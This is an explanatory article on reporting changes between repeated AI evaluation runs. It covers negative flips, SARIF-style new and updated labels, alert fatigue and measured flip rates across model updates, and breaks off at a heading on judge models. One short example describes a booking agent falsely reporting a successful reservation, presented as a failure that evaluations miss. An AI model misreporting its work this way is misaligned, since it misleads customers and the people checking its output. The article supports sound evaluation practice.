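# Reporting changes between repeated AI evaluation runs without hiding new failures

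## What does it mean to compare one AI evaluation run with an earlier one?

In an AI evaluation, a tester gives an AI system an input and applies a scoring rule to the output. Developers, government institutes and outside testers group these tests into suites of hundreds or thousands, which they rerun often because the model, the software around it and the tests keep changing. Each rerun produces another list of failures, most of which its readers have usually seen before. A report of only the changes since an earlier run is much quicker to read, but it can leave out new failures, depending on what its makers count as a change.

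Reviewers compare a later evaluation run, called the candidate run, with an earlier one, called the baseline run, to learn what changed.

### What a run consists of

A run begins with a set of items, or test cases. An item might be a question, a harmful request or a task for an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools). *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, calls an item a "task" and each attempt at it a "trial". Testers often make several trials per item, since a model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next.

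The model answers the items under particular settings: the wording of the prompt, how randomly it chooses words (the temperature), how much reasoning it may do before it answers, whether its safeguards are on, and which company's servers run it. An agent also needs a harness, the software that passes inputs to the model and carries out its tool calls, so a test of an agent always tests the model and harness together.

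A scorer then turns each response into a result. The scorer may be a string comparison, a set of unit tests, a human, or a model judge (a language model that scores another model's answers). A "failure" is a response that the scorer rejected, sometimes wrongly. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy. It failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the customer.

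Finally, comparing two runs depends on having a full record of each. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations. According to *Log Files*, part of the Inspect documentation, each log holds the run's status, the model and its settings, every item with its input, output, target answer and score, the overall results and any errors. The status matters because a run that crashed halfway contains fewer results, so it can show fewer failures than a complete one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of ten governments and similar bodies, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), recommends that testers also keep the model judge's logs, the model version, the provider and the exact version of the evaluation code.

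To compare two runs, a tool has to match each item in the candidate run with the same item in the baseline run. NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs* describes a command that pairs results by problem number and repeat, labels each pair as a regression, an improvement or no change, and can list the problems whose result changed. This pairing works only if each item keeps the same number in both runs. Inspect can number items automatically in dataset order, so if somebody shuffles the dataset between runs, item 17 becomes a different question. UK AISI raises this problem for resuming interrupted runs, but it also applies to comparing last month's run with today's.

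What else must stay the same depends on what the testers want to learn. NVIDIA tells users to match the benchmark, the portion of the dataset, the prompt template, the number of repeats and the maximum number of problems. The International Network separates scoring from generation. The scoring criteria and graders should always be the same in both runs, or a change in the judging will look like a change in the model. Prompts and inference settings are a harder case, because a tester who wants to know the most that each model can do may have to prompt each one differently. A changed result then reflects the model and its prompt together.

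### Two kinds of failure

In a capability evaluation, a failure is a task the model did not complete correctly, such as a wrong answer or code that does not pass its unit tests. In a safety evaluation, a failure is harmful or unwanted behaviour, which can include giving an accurate answer. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes an assistant in a clinical research platform that is meant to answer questions about configuration and documentation. If a user asks for a diagnosis and the assistant gives one, it has exceeded its permitted scope, even if the diagnosis is right.

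The same response can pass one kind of suite and fail another. A refusal fails a capability item but passes most safety items that contain a harmful request. An update that makes a model generally more cautious will therefore tend to produce new failures in a capability suite and repairs in a safety suite. A badly broken model may also look safer, because garbled text rarely helps anyone do harm. Readers of a list of changed results need to know which kind of suite it came from.

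The two kinds also call for different ways of combining trials. The International Network suggests using average accuracy to assess typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one trial out of ten, a safety team may reasonably mark the whole item as failed, while a capability team would not be concerned by one wrong answer in ten. Either rule works as long as both runs use the same one.

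### Why testers run the same evaluation again

The most obvious time to compare two runs is when there is a new model version. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of evaluation suite. The first measures what an agent can do and should start with a low pass rate. The second, a regression suite, checks whether the agent still handles everything it used to, so its pass rate should be close to 100%. As agents improve, items from the first kind of suite can move into the second, where the team runs them continuously to catch any decline.

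A product can also change while its model stays the same. Zhou lists new prompt templates and updates to the documents that a system retrieves, either of which can alter behaviour with no visible change to the application's code. On April 16, 2026, for example, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) to make its coding agent, Claude Code, less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction made the agent's code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later. Two earlier changes had already made the agent worse. One altered the default reasoning effort, and the other introduced a caching bug that Anthropic fixed on April 10. Each of the three changes affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. InfoQ (2026),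 a software news site, attributes the evaluations' failure partly to a suite too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality, and reports that Anthropic will now run broader suites for each model whenever the system prompt changes.

Changes to the inference stack, the software that runs the model, can also make results differ between runs. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic notice from August 2025 about a faulty upgrade to the company's stack. For 56.5 hours, some requests to Claude Opus 4.1 got worse answers, malformed responses or problems with tool calls, although the model's name and version number stayed the same.

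In that case the company told its customers, but companies often don't. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which outside users reach a model, at ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the next token, a word or piece of a word. These probabilities vary slightly from request to request, so the researchers looked for shifts far larger than an endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

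A shift of this kind is only a reason to rerun an evaluation suite, because it could come from new hardware as easily as from a new model and doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse. The checks are cheap enough to run on a schedule. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of checking one endpoint hourly for a year at 14 cents, compared with $332 for hourly runs of a 100-question multiple-choice test. They also mention DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Full suites cost much more, so most teams run them only on particular occasions, and a long time may pass between the baseline run and the candidate run.

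### Twenty-six changes behind 0.2 points

Take an invented suite of 1,000 items. The baseline run had 60 failures and the candidate run has 62. Sorting the items by their result in both runs gives this table:

| | Passes in the candidate run | Fails in the candidate run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed in the baseline run** | 926 | 14 | 940 |
| **Failed in the baseline run** | 12 | 48 | 60 |
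| **Total** | 938 | 62 | 1,000 |

The pass rate falls 0.2 percentage points, from 94.0% to 93.8%. Hardly anyone would notice the change on a chart of scores over time. Yet 26 items have different results, with 14 going from pass to fail and 12 from fail to pass. An item whose result differs between the two runs, in either direction, is a flip.

The score moves so little because it depends on the difference between the two groups, and the number of flips depends on their sum:

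$$\text{change in score} = \frac{12 - 14}{1000} = -0.2 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{flips} = 12 + 14 = 26$$

The totals alone don't determine the number of flips. The same two scores would result from 2 flips, if all 60 old failures had persisted and two more items had failed, or from 122, if all 60 had passed and 62 other items had failed. NVIDIA makes the same point about its own tool, noting that a candidate can improve on some problems and regress on others while its headline score stays the same.

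A reviewer could ignore the score and read every failure in the candidate run. That list has 62 entries, 48 of which were also on the previous list. At five minutes each, reading them takes a little over five hours, and four of those hours are spent on failures somebody has already looked at. The 14 items that used to pass are scattered among the rest, unmarked. After a few such lists, reviewers start to skim, a tendency known as alert fatigue. Reading only the 14 new failures would take 70 minutes, though some may have failed only because a model's answers vary at random between runs.

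### Negative flips and other new failures

Researchers call each of those 14 items a negative flip because it passed in the baseline run and failed in the candidate run. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) write $c_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $c_{\text{new}}(x)$ for the old and new models' results on item $x$, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The item is a negative flip when $c_{\text{old}}(x) = 1$ and $c_{\text{new}}(x) = 0$. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a paper on image classification, uses the term positive flip for the reverse case, a wrong answer that becomes right.

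Sheng and Lu give three examples from the update of Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, two open-weight models from Alibaba. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the old model chose the blue whale, which the answer key accepts, and the new one chose the howler monkey. An arithmetic problem asks how much a teacher earns in a week from five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. The old model correctly answered $7,425. The new one answered $2,925, the result of counting one weekday instead of five. In the third example, a programming task about colliding cars, the new model wrote the wrong formula. Across the study's three groups of tasks, the new model's accuracy averaged about 4 points higher than the old one's.

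A new failure is any failure that the baseline run did not contain. Negative flips are one kind, and they are easy to compute because they occupy one cell of the table. Two other kinds fall outside that cell.

One kind of new failure is a failure on an item added since the earlier run. For example, a team might learn of a new way to get round a model's safeguards and add 50 test prompts for it. If the candidate model fails on 20 of them, none of the 20 is a negative flip, because the prompts have no earlier results. A tool that only compares paired results would leave these failures out, though they may well be the ones the team most wanted to know about, since it had just written tests for them.

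A new failure can also go unnoticed among the 48 items that failed in both runs, because an item can fail in a worse way than before. Anthropic notes that an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation, and that the test should check the database. Suppose that in the baseline run the agent found no seat and told the customer so, and that in the candidate run it again makes no booking but reports a successful one. The database check fails both times, so the item stays among the 48, although the customer now wrongly believes they have a ticket. In a safety suite, the equivalent might be an answer that was vaguely harmful in the baseline run and gives usable instructions in the candidate run.

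When a scorer gives marks on a scale, the choice of pass mark can have the same effect among the passes. By default, NVIDIA's command counts any score above zero as correct, though its documentation recommends a threshold of 0.5 for benchmarks that use a judge. Under the default, an answer that drops from 0.9 to 0.1 still passes, so it isn't counted as a flip.

So a report that lists only negative flips would show the reviewer 14 items, all worth a look, but would omit failures on added items and known failures that have become worse. The wider definition takes more work to apply, because a person or a model judge has to read all 48 known failures again to find out whether any has become worse, and the shorter report was supposed to save that work. Merging failures that look alike can also hide a new problem in an old one, and dropping flips that look like chance can drop a real one. Any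 rule that shortens the report can remove something that matters, and whoever writes the rule has to choose what to remove before anyone has read it.

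## How do security scanners show only new findings, and does that help?

Software teams dealt with long, repetitive lists of failures well before AI evaluators did. A static analysis tool, one common kind of security scanner, reads a program's source code without running it and lists places that look wrong, called findings, such as a password left in a file or a variable that may be empty when the program uses it. On a large project, one round of scanning can produce hundreds of thousands of findings. According to OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Plus Errata 01* (2023), a standard file format for scanner results, some teams respond by first keeping new problems out of the code and then working through the old ones. To keep new problems out, they need a way to tell new findings from old ones.

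### From a finding to a label

The scanner writes each finding to a log, with the rule that the code breaks, a message, the file and the line. A second program, the result management system, stores the logs of many scans. It computes a fingerprint for each finding, which is an identifier built from the finding's own details, and looks for the same fingerprint in an earlier scan, the baseline run. Each finding then gets one of four labels. This table quotes the definitions in version 2.1.0, the current one, and adds what each label would cover in the invented suite of 1,000 items:

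| Label | Definition | In the invented suite |
|---|---|---|
| **New** | "detected in the current run but was not detected in the baseline run" | The 14 negative flips, and failures on any added items |
| **Unchanged** | In both runs, with no change "that the tool considers significant" | Those of the 48 known failures that look the same as before |
| **Updated** | In both runs, but "changed between those two runs in a way that the tool considers significant" | Those of the 48 that now fail differently |
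| **Absent** | "detected in the baseline run but was not detected in the current run" | The 12 items that now pass |

OASIS suggests that a system might open a bug report for a finding labelled new, amend the existing report for one labelled updated, close the report for one labelled absent and do nothing for one labelled unchanged. If any finding in a log has a label, every finding must have one, so a tool can't label only the easy cases.

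Unlike a list of negative flips, the "updated" label can cover a known failure that has become worse, such as the booking agent's. But what counts as a significant change depends on the tool, and one that compares only pass and fail would label the agent's failure "unchanged."

When a finding disappears from a scan, someone may have fixed the code, but they may also have deleted the file or switched off the rule, or the scan may have stopped early. A log that lists only problems can't show whether the code was fixed. SARIF lets a scanner also record that a rule ran and found no problem, or that the rule did not apply, and a log with those entries would show the difference. Evaluation logs normally avoid this difficulty because they record passes too.

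The labels also depend on which scan is the baseline. In one of OASIS's examples, a nightly build compares each scan with the one from the night before. A developer introduces a bug, and that night's log labels the finding "new." The next night, though the code hasn't changed, the log labels the same finding "unchanged." OASIS raises this because software that reads the logs may do needless work when the log file changes. The consequence is worse for people, because a reviewer who skips the first night's report will never see the bug marked as new.

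### How the software decides that two findings are the same

A system can't reliably recognize an old finding by its file and line number, because edits to the file can change the line number. If a developer adds ten lines at the top of a file, every finding below them moves down by ten, and a system that matched on line numbers would report all those findings as new. OASIS therefore tells systems to leave absolute line numbers out of the fingerprint and to build it from details such as the scanner's name, the rule's identifier and the file's path.

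Those details can be too few to tell two findings apart. OASIS gives the example of a scanner that searches documentation for politically sensitive words and names the word only in its message. If a file already contained one such word and somebody added another, both findings would have the same scanner, rule and path, so the system would match the new finding to the old one. SARIF therefore lets scanners supply partial fingerprints, which are extra pieces of identifying information (here, the word itself) that the system can combine with its own. When a finding has several partial fingerprints, the system may require all, most or any one of them to match.

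Strict matching sometimes splits one finding into an old one and a new one, which wastes a reviewer's time. Loose matching sometimes merges two different findings, so the newer one doesn't appear in the report. OASIS asks for both errors to be rare as far as feasible, but it considers a fingerprint "stable enough" if the team can manage the findings wrongly reported as new, a test that doesn't cover wrongly merged findings.

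Improving a fingerprinting method would make every old finding look new. To prevent this, SARIF attaches a version number to each fingerprint. If one log holds versions 1 and 2 and another holds versions 2 and 3, the system compares the version 2 fingerprints.

While the format was still a draft, its committee discussed the order in which to try different kinds of match. In OASIS's *partialFingerprints* thread of May 2018, Michael Fanning of Microsoft, later an editor of the published standard, described a procedure that starts with the strongest evidence:

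1. The matcher loads the baseline, in which each finding already has an identifier, and then the new log.
2. It pairs up the files, allowing for renamed ones, and compares them line by line to see which lines stayed, moved, appeared or vanished.
3. It matches findings whose exact location agrees, using that comparison or a precise name, such as the full name of a function.
4. For the findings left over, it falls back on partial fingerprints, such as the code surrounding the problem.
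5. Each matched finding takes over the identifier from the baseline, and the matcher updates its label.

The order matters when a developer has pasted the same faulty lines into a file twice, because the surrounding text may not distinguish the copies but their positions will. Fanning called a match on partial fingerprints speculative. In the same thread, a committee member from Fortify, which makes a scanner, described a complex algorithm that builds each identifier from file names, rules and where the data comes from and ends up, but it sometimes gives the same issue two identifiers. Fortify's system then suggests which findings are probably the same issue, and a user has to confirm each suggestion.

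In an AI evaluation, the item number identifies where a failure occurred, as the exact location does in a security scan. It is harder to tell whether two failures on the same item are the same failure, because a model may word the same mistake differently each time.

### GitHub's simpler scheme

GitHub's documentation page *SARIF support for code scanning* describes a much simpler scheme. The code-hosting site accepts logs from any scanner that writes SARIF and turns the findings into alerts. Each alert should appear only once, however many scans report it. A scanner may supply several partial fingerprints, but the site uses only one, a hash (a short code computed from a longer text) for the line at the finding's main location. If the log lacks this hash, the site's upload tool tries to compute it from the source files. The site doesn't do this for logs uploaded through the programming interface,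 so users may see duplicate alerts.

The rule's identifier and the file's path also have to stay the same from scan to scan. When the path differs, GitHub closes the old alert and opens a new one for the same problem. Suppose a team moves a file with 30 old findings to another folder. The next scan will show 30 closed alerts and 30 new ones, even though the file's contents haven't changed. If the file also had a real new problem, it would be one of 31 new alerts. An evaluation team that renames its items would likewise see old failures reported as new.

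A changed scanner can have a similar effect, because a new version with a better rule may report problems in code that nobody has touched for years. GitHub uses the scanner's version number to track when findings may have changed because of the tool rather than the code. An evaluation likewise needs to record the version of its scorer.

The site filters alerts further for a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the main code. It shows an alert there only if the request adds or edits every line that the alert identifies, so the author doesn't have to read about old problems elsewhere in the file. But a change can also break a line it doesn't touch. If a developer edits a function so that it sometimes returns nothing, an older function that calls it may crash. The alert for that older line is new, but it won't appear in the pull request's results.

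### Findings that come back

Four labels are enough for two runs but not for a longer history. If a flaw appears in the March scan, is missing in April and returns in May, comparing May with April labels it new, even though the team has seen it before. Vulnerability scanners, which check computers and networks for known weaknesses, often have a further state for this, "reopened" or "resurfaced". One common cause is an administrator rebuilding a server from an old disk image that lacks a security update.

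The extra state helps narrow down the cause. Somebody may have undone an earlier fix, the fix may never have fully worked, or the April scan may have missed the flaw. SARIF has no such label, but its schema in SchemaStore (a public collection of file-format definitions) has optional fields for the dates when a scanner first and last detected a finding. A finding labeled "new" with a first-detection date several months ago has come back.

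In an AI evaluation, a failure can also reappear by chance. An item that failed in March, passed in April and fails in May may be one that the model gets right about half the time, in which case nothing has changed. A reviewer who sees only the word "new", without the item's history, may spend an afternoon looking for a cause instead of quickly considering chance.

### What happened at Facebook

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, an article by members of the company's static analysis teams, reports that developers fixed far more issues when a scanner raised them during code review. The scanner, Infer, looks for crashes, memory errors and similar bugs in mobile apps and server code. At first the team ran it nightly on the entire Android codebase, went through the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers acted on almost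 none. The team then set Infer to run on each proposed change and post its findings as code review comments. Developers fixed over 70% of the issues reported this way, although the analysis was the same and so was the false positive rate, which the team believed was below 20%.

Twenty to thirty issues is a small sample, and the article gives the first fix rate as 0% in one place and "near zero" in another. Chance still can't explain the gap, because at a 70% fix rate the developers would have fixed 14 to 21 of them.

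During code review, Infer normally reports only issues that the change introduces. It identifies older ones by a hash of the bug's type and the parts of the error message that don't depend on location. The shorter list probably doesn't explain the higher fix rate, because the team had already cut the nightly list to a few dozen issues at most and divided them among developers.

Several other things changed at the same time. Infer's comments arrived while developers were still working on the code (the team aimed for 15 to 20 minutes), whereas a nightly report interrupted whatever they were doing next. The comments also went to the person who had just made the change. For the nightly issues, the team had to guess whom to ask, and the person who caused a bug might have left the company. Facebook's developers gave these two reasons when the team asked why the response was so different. A third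 reason is probably that code is easier to fix before it is merged into the main codebase, while a reviewer is already looking at it.

Issues weren't randomly assigned to the two methods, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed to the 70-point difference. A cleaner test would send some new findings to developers during review and others a day later. The fix rate also depends on the kind of bug. It was about 50% for a later Infer analysis that looks for errors that occur when two parts of a program use the same memory at once. Developers still told the team they valued these reports because such errors are hard to track down.

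An AI developer could copy more of this for a system prompt edit than for a new model version. The person who edited the prompt could have the evaluation results within the hour and would know what to undo. A new model version may be the work of hundreds of people, and a failure in it can't be traced to a particular line of code.

The article's other scanner, Zoncolan, shows why it helps to keep the full list as well. It searches more than 100 million lines of web code for security and privacy flaws. For its most reliable categories of finding, it comments directly on a proposed change. Less certain findings go to a security engineer on call, and the rest end up on a master list of everything the scanner has found in the codebase, which security engineers can search and filter. In six months, Zoncolan's checks on proposed changes prevented 211 severe problems, and the master list revealed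 122 more. Checks on changes alone would have missed those 122, more than a third of the total. Some of them may have been recent, because only about a third of the scanner's categories ran on proposed changes, so a report limited to changes can leave out recent problems as well as old ones.

### Nine real alerts in 509

Long lists of alerts are tiring mainly because so few of the alerts are real. Take a suite of 10,000 checks in which an update has caused 10 real regressions. Suppose the detection method flags 90% of real regressions and also, wrongly, 5% of the checks where nothing has got worse. The share of alerts that are real is then

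$$\frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.9 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 9{,}990} = \frac{9}{508.5} \approx 1.8\%$$

So the method raises about 509 alerts, of which 9 are real, and misses the tenth regression. At five minutes an alert, reading them all takes 42 hours. Only about one alert in 57 is real, so a reviewer who stops after the first 50 will, on average, have found slightly less than one regression.

This is the base-rate problem. When real events are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Catching every regression instead of 90% would raise the share of real alerts only to 2%. Cutting the false alarm rate would help much more. At a rate of 0.5%, 9 of about 59 alerts would be real, or 15%. For half of the alerts to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

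Showing only new alerts is another way to remove false ones, and it can work very well with scanners. A scanner that wrongly flags a piece of code will usually flag it in the same way on the next run. The repeated false alarm gets the same fingerprint, so the report leaves it out as unchanged. If nine in ten of the false alarms above were repeats, about 50 would remain, and the share of real alerts would again be 15%.

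A language model's false alarms repeat less reliably, because an item that the model fails at random can look new in any run. Comparing runs removes the stable false alarms, such as an item with a wrong answer key, but not the random ones. OASIS notes that some scanners also use random sampling and suggests fixing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, so that a repeated scan gives the same results. Testers who reach a model through a company's servers often can't fix the seed.

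### What researchers have measured about alert fatigue

Analysts in security operations centres, who watch an organisation's networks for attacks, face much worse odds than one in 57. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 works, 87 of which it treats as core studies. One of the works measured alerts at a single large centre and could link only about 0.01% of each day's alerts to a true attack. According to the survey, analysts who face constant false alarms write blanket rules that hide whole classes of alert, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools supply, all habits that a careful attacker can exploit.

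Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three quantities: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the false positive rate, and the fall in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift. Fatigue begins when any of these exceeds what the centre can tolerate. An evaluation team could measure the first quantity by counting the reported failures that nobody opened. To measure the fall in accuracy, it could slip a few failures with known verdicts into the list and check how often reviewers judge them correctly late in the day.

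Researchers have measured the alerts far more often than the analysts, and the studies in the survey typically report how much a filter shortens the list or how well it sorts it. A system called DeepCASE groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once, and it cut the workload by about 90% in its developers' tests. Another filter, which Ban helped to build, reduced false positives by 53% on a company's logs, but its developers didn't follow it over a longer period. Only a small share of the 87 core studies tested a system in a working centre. The survey relies largely on analysts' own accounts for the claim that constant false alarms make people's decisions worse.

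The survey also describes how to design a filter when a false alarm takes up an analyst's time but a hidden attack can do unlimited damage. The designer should first limit the share of real attacks that the filter may hide, typically to below 2% in production systems, and then remove as many alerts as that limit allows. If the designer starts instead from the report length that reviewers would like, that length will determine the share of attacks the filter hides.

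### Ranking alerts instead of hiding them

Risk-based alerting, a method popular with security teams, scores each alert partly by what else is happening around it. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic mean little separately, but together on one computer in one day they suggest an infection. Companies using the method have reported large gains, including 80% fewer alerts in one case, but have not backed these reports with controlled tests.

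*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic evaluation. The researchers used eight sets of alerts, seven from simulated networks and one from a real company where they staged an attack, with every alert labelled as real or false. They scored the alerts on five features: the severity of the rule that raised the alert, how many alerts came from the same machine at around the same time, how many different kinds of alert were among them, how rare the scored alert's kind was, and how irregular its timing was.

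Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A shuffled list scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Ranking by a weighted combination of the five features averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. The weights for each set came from the other seven sets. In a set with 44 real alerts among 9,186, the top tenth of the combined ranking contained 43 of the 44, while the top tenth by severity would contain 28.6 on average. In another set, with 51 real alerts among 1,819, the top tenth of the combined ranking contained 50 of the 51, while the top tenth by severity would contain 7.7 on average.

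These scores use alerts from both before and after the one being scored, so a centre has to wait for later alerts before it can rank anything. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75, barely better than severity alone. That would be a serious drawback in a centre that must respond within minutes, but not for an evaluation report, which is read after the whole run is over. A bigger limitation is that no analysts took part in the study. It shows that the method puts real alerts near the top, but not whether the people reading them become less tired or make better decisions.

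The result on rarity is the most relevant to reports of new failures. Ranking alerts by rarity is a more general way of putting new kinds of alert first, because a kind that has never occurred before gets the highest rarity score. This ranking averaged 0.48, no better than a random order.

The scores behind that average range from 0.02 to 0.99, and some of the low ones come from unusual data. In the set where rarity did worst, 98% of the alerts came from the attack, so the rare alerts were mostly harmless. In the set with 44 real alerts among 9,186, which is closer to what analysts normally face, rarity alone scored 0.99. But it scored only 0.40 in another set where real alerts were scarce, with 51 among 1,819. Seven of the eight recordings covered less than a week, and the researchers judged rarity over a day at most, so they couldn't test how well it works when a centre has months of history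 to compare with. On this evidence, newness can be an excellent or a misleading sign that an alert is real, and it's hard to know in advance which.

The best single feature was the number of different kinds of alert on the same machine within about an hour. It scored 0.87 on average and beat chance in all eight sets. The study didn't test anything similar on AI evaluations, but a report could move a negative flip up the list when other items in the same slice (a group of related items that the team tracks together) have also begun to fail. Six arithmetic flips in one run, each on a different kind of problem, would deserve a look before a single flip, which might be chance.

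## How many new failures does a model update bring?

In the invented suite, the update broke 14 of the 940 items that used to pass. Real updates have usually broken a larger share, even when they raised the overall score. Nearly all published counts cover only negative flips, not other kinds of new failure.

### The negative flip rate

Researchers usually report the negative flip rate, the share of previously correct items that are now wrong. For the invented suite it is

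$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\text{items with } c_{\text{old}} = 1 \text{ and } c_{\text{new}} = 0}{\text{items with } c_{\text{old}} = 1} = \frac{14}{940} \approx 1.5\%$$

Sheng and Lu define the measure this way, but two earlier papers divided by all the items, which gives 14/1,000, or 1.4%. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure for image classifiers, and *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) applied it to language models.

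The two versions of the rate are nearly equal when the old model passes almost everything, but can differ greatly otherwise. In one update that Sheng and Lu tested, the old model had solved 449 of about 5,000 maths problems, and the new model failed 248 of those. The rate is 55% by their definition, which divides by the 449 solved problems, and about 5% by the older one, which divides by all the problems.

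The early experiments also found that flips occur without any intended change to the model. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were right on 78.3% of the images, yet they differed on 10.4%. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one classifier with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of all images without raising accuracy. When Xie and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, and changed only the random seed, between 2.3% and 4.2% of all items flipped from right to wrong on four language tasks. On one of those tasks, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points but flipped 2.8% of the items from right to wrong, eight times the gain.

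*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* is one of several papers that try to reduce negative flips through training. Yan and colleagues also tried this. They trained the new classifier to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one got right, and cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% at about the same accuracy. An outside tester can't change how the model is trained and has to count the flips that remain.

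### Thirty comparisons of open-weight models

Sheng and Lu (August 2026) provide the most detailed counts for modern chat models. They tested the old and new versions from five updates within model families on six benchmarks, covering multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and the harder GPQA), maths problems (GSM8K, at school level, and the harder MATH) and short programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP). Each cell gives the number of negative flips, the number of items the old model got right, and the rate.

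| | Qwen2.5 → 3 | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | Qwen2 → 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU-Pro** | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) | 277 of 951 (29.1%) | 234 of 826 (28.3%) | 274 of 999 (27.4%) | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
| **GPQA** | 61 of 147 (41.5%) | 40 of 136 (29.4%) | 38 of 126 (30.2%) | 61 of 136 (44.9%) | 60 of 127 (47.2%) |
| **GSM8K** | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) | 85 of 1,047 (8.1%) | 132 of 559 (23.6%) | 45 of 1,075 (4.2%) | 32 of 657 (4.9%) |
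| **MATH** | 180 of 3,437 (5.2%) | 228 of 1,139 (20.0%) | 248 of 449 (55.2%) | 152 of 2,510 (6.1%) | 115 of 650 (17.7%) |
| **HumanEval** | 15 of 125 (12.0%) | 17 of 86 (19.8%) | 10 of 43 (23.3%) | 12 of 115 (10.4%) | 17 of 67 (25.4%) |
| **MBPP** | 40 of 296 (13.5%) | 26 of 257 (10.1%) | 17 of 121 (14.0%) | 29 of 248 (11.7%) | 24 of 186 (12.9%) |

The new version scored higher in 29 of the 30 comparisons. The exception was Llama on MMLU-Pro, where accuracy fell by 0.6 points. But on every benchmark, each new version failed at least 2.6% of the problems the old version had solved. Gemma gained 35.6 points on GSM8K, but its new version failed 32 problems that the old one had solved.

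The highest rates partly reflect lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, and these models answered only about a third of the questions correctly. A model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and if its successor guesses independently, three in four of those lucky answers will become "new failures". These failures don't show a loss of ability, because the older model didn't know the answers either.

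The closest match for a regression suite with a 94% pass rate is Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, where the old model already solved about nine in ten problems. At its negative flip rate of 2.6%, the invented suite would have about 24 negative flips instead of 14. The new model has only 62 failures in total, so the rate couldn't exceed 6.6% even if all of them were new.

All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Sheng and Lu switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. They collected one answer per item, always using the most probable next token, so a rerun should give the same answer. But one answer can't show whether the old model would solve an item only some of the time. Some of the flips in the table are therefore due to chance, and these data can't show how many.

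### Predicting which items will flip

Sheng and Lu mainly aimed to predict the flips. If a developer knew which requests the new model was likely to get wrong, it could send them to a person or back to the old model. An evaluation team doesn't need these predictions for items with an answer key, since it can run both models and check their answers, but live requests have no answer key.

They tried two groups of signals. The first comes from one model alone, such as its confidence in its answer. The second compares the two versions, for example by measuring how much the update changed the probability of a given piece of text (likelihood drift) or the model's internal representation of it. They used the new model's confidence as a baseline and checked whether each of the other signals improved on it. They again used AUROC as the score, here for ranking negative flips above items that stayed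 correct.

On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85, and adding other single-model signals rarely helped. Confidence scored only 0.57 to 0.68 on MATH, where likelihood drift helped for three of the five updates. On HumanEval, likelihood drift raised the score by 0.215 for Gemma and lowered it by 0.112 for Mistral. Combining several comparison signals rarely beat the best single one.

One comparison signal, the difference between the two models' probabilities for the multiple-choice options, had near-perfect scores of 0.94 to 1.00 on MMLU-Pro. However, it mostly detects a flip that has already happened, because if the old model chose the right option and the new one chooses another, the new one must be wrong. Sheng and Lu report this signal separately.

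They suggest that no signal works for every task because the tasks have different kinds of answer. A multiple-choice answer depends on one decision, and the model's confidence captures most of what matters about it. A program can fail because of any line in it, and a model can write faulty code fluently and with high confidence. They call this a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why updates differ on the same benchmark. I think some of these differences are due to small samples, since HumanEval had only 10 to 17 flips per update.

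The old model's low confidence identified flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro (0.74 to 0.84) but hardly better than chance on HumanEval (0.44 to 0.64), so the flips are not simply the items that were hard for the old model.

In a practical test, Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model in three cases. With Gemma on HumanEval, this repaired 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three problems. With Llama on MBPP, it repaired 31%, but the old model got as many other problems wrong, so accuracy didn't change. They also chose the signals after seeing the results, which a developer couldn't do with live traffic.

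### When the updated model is a judge

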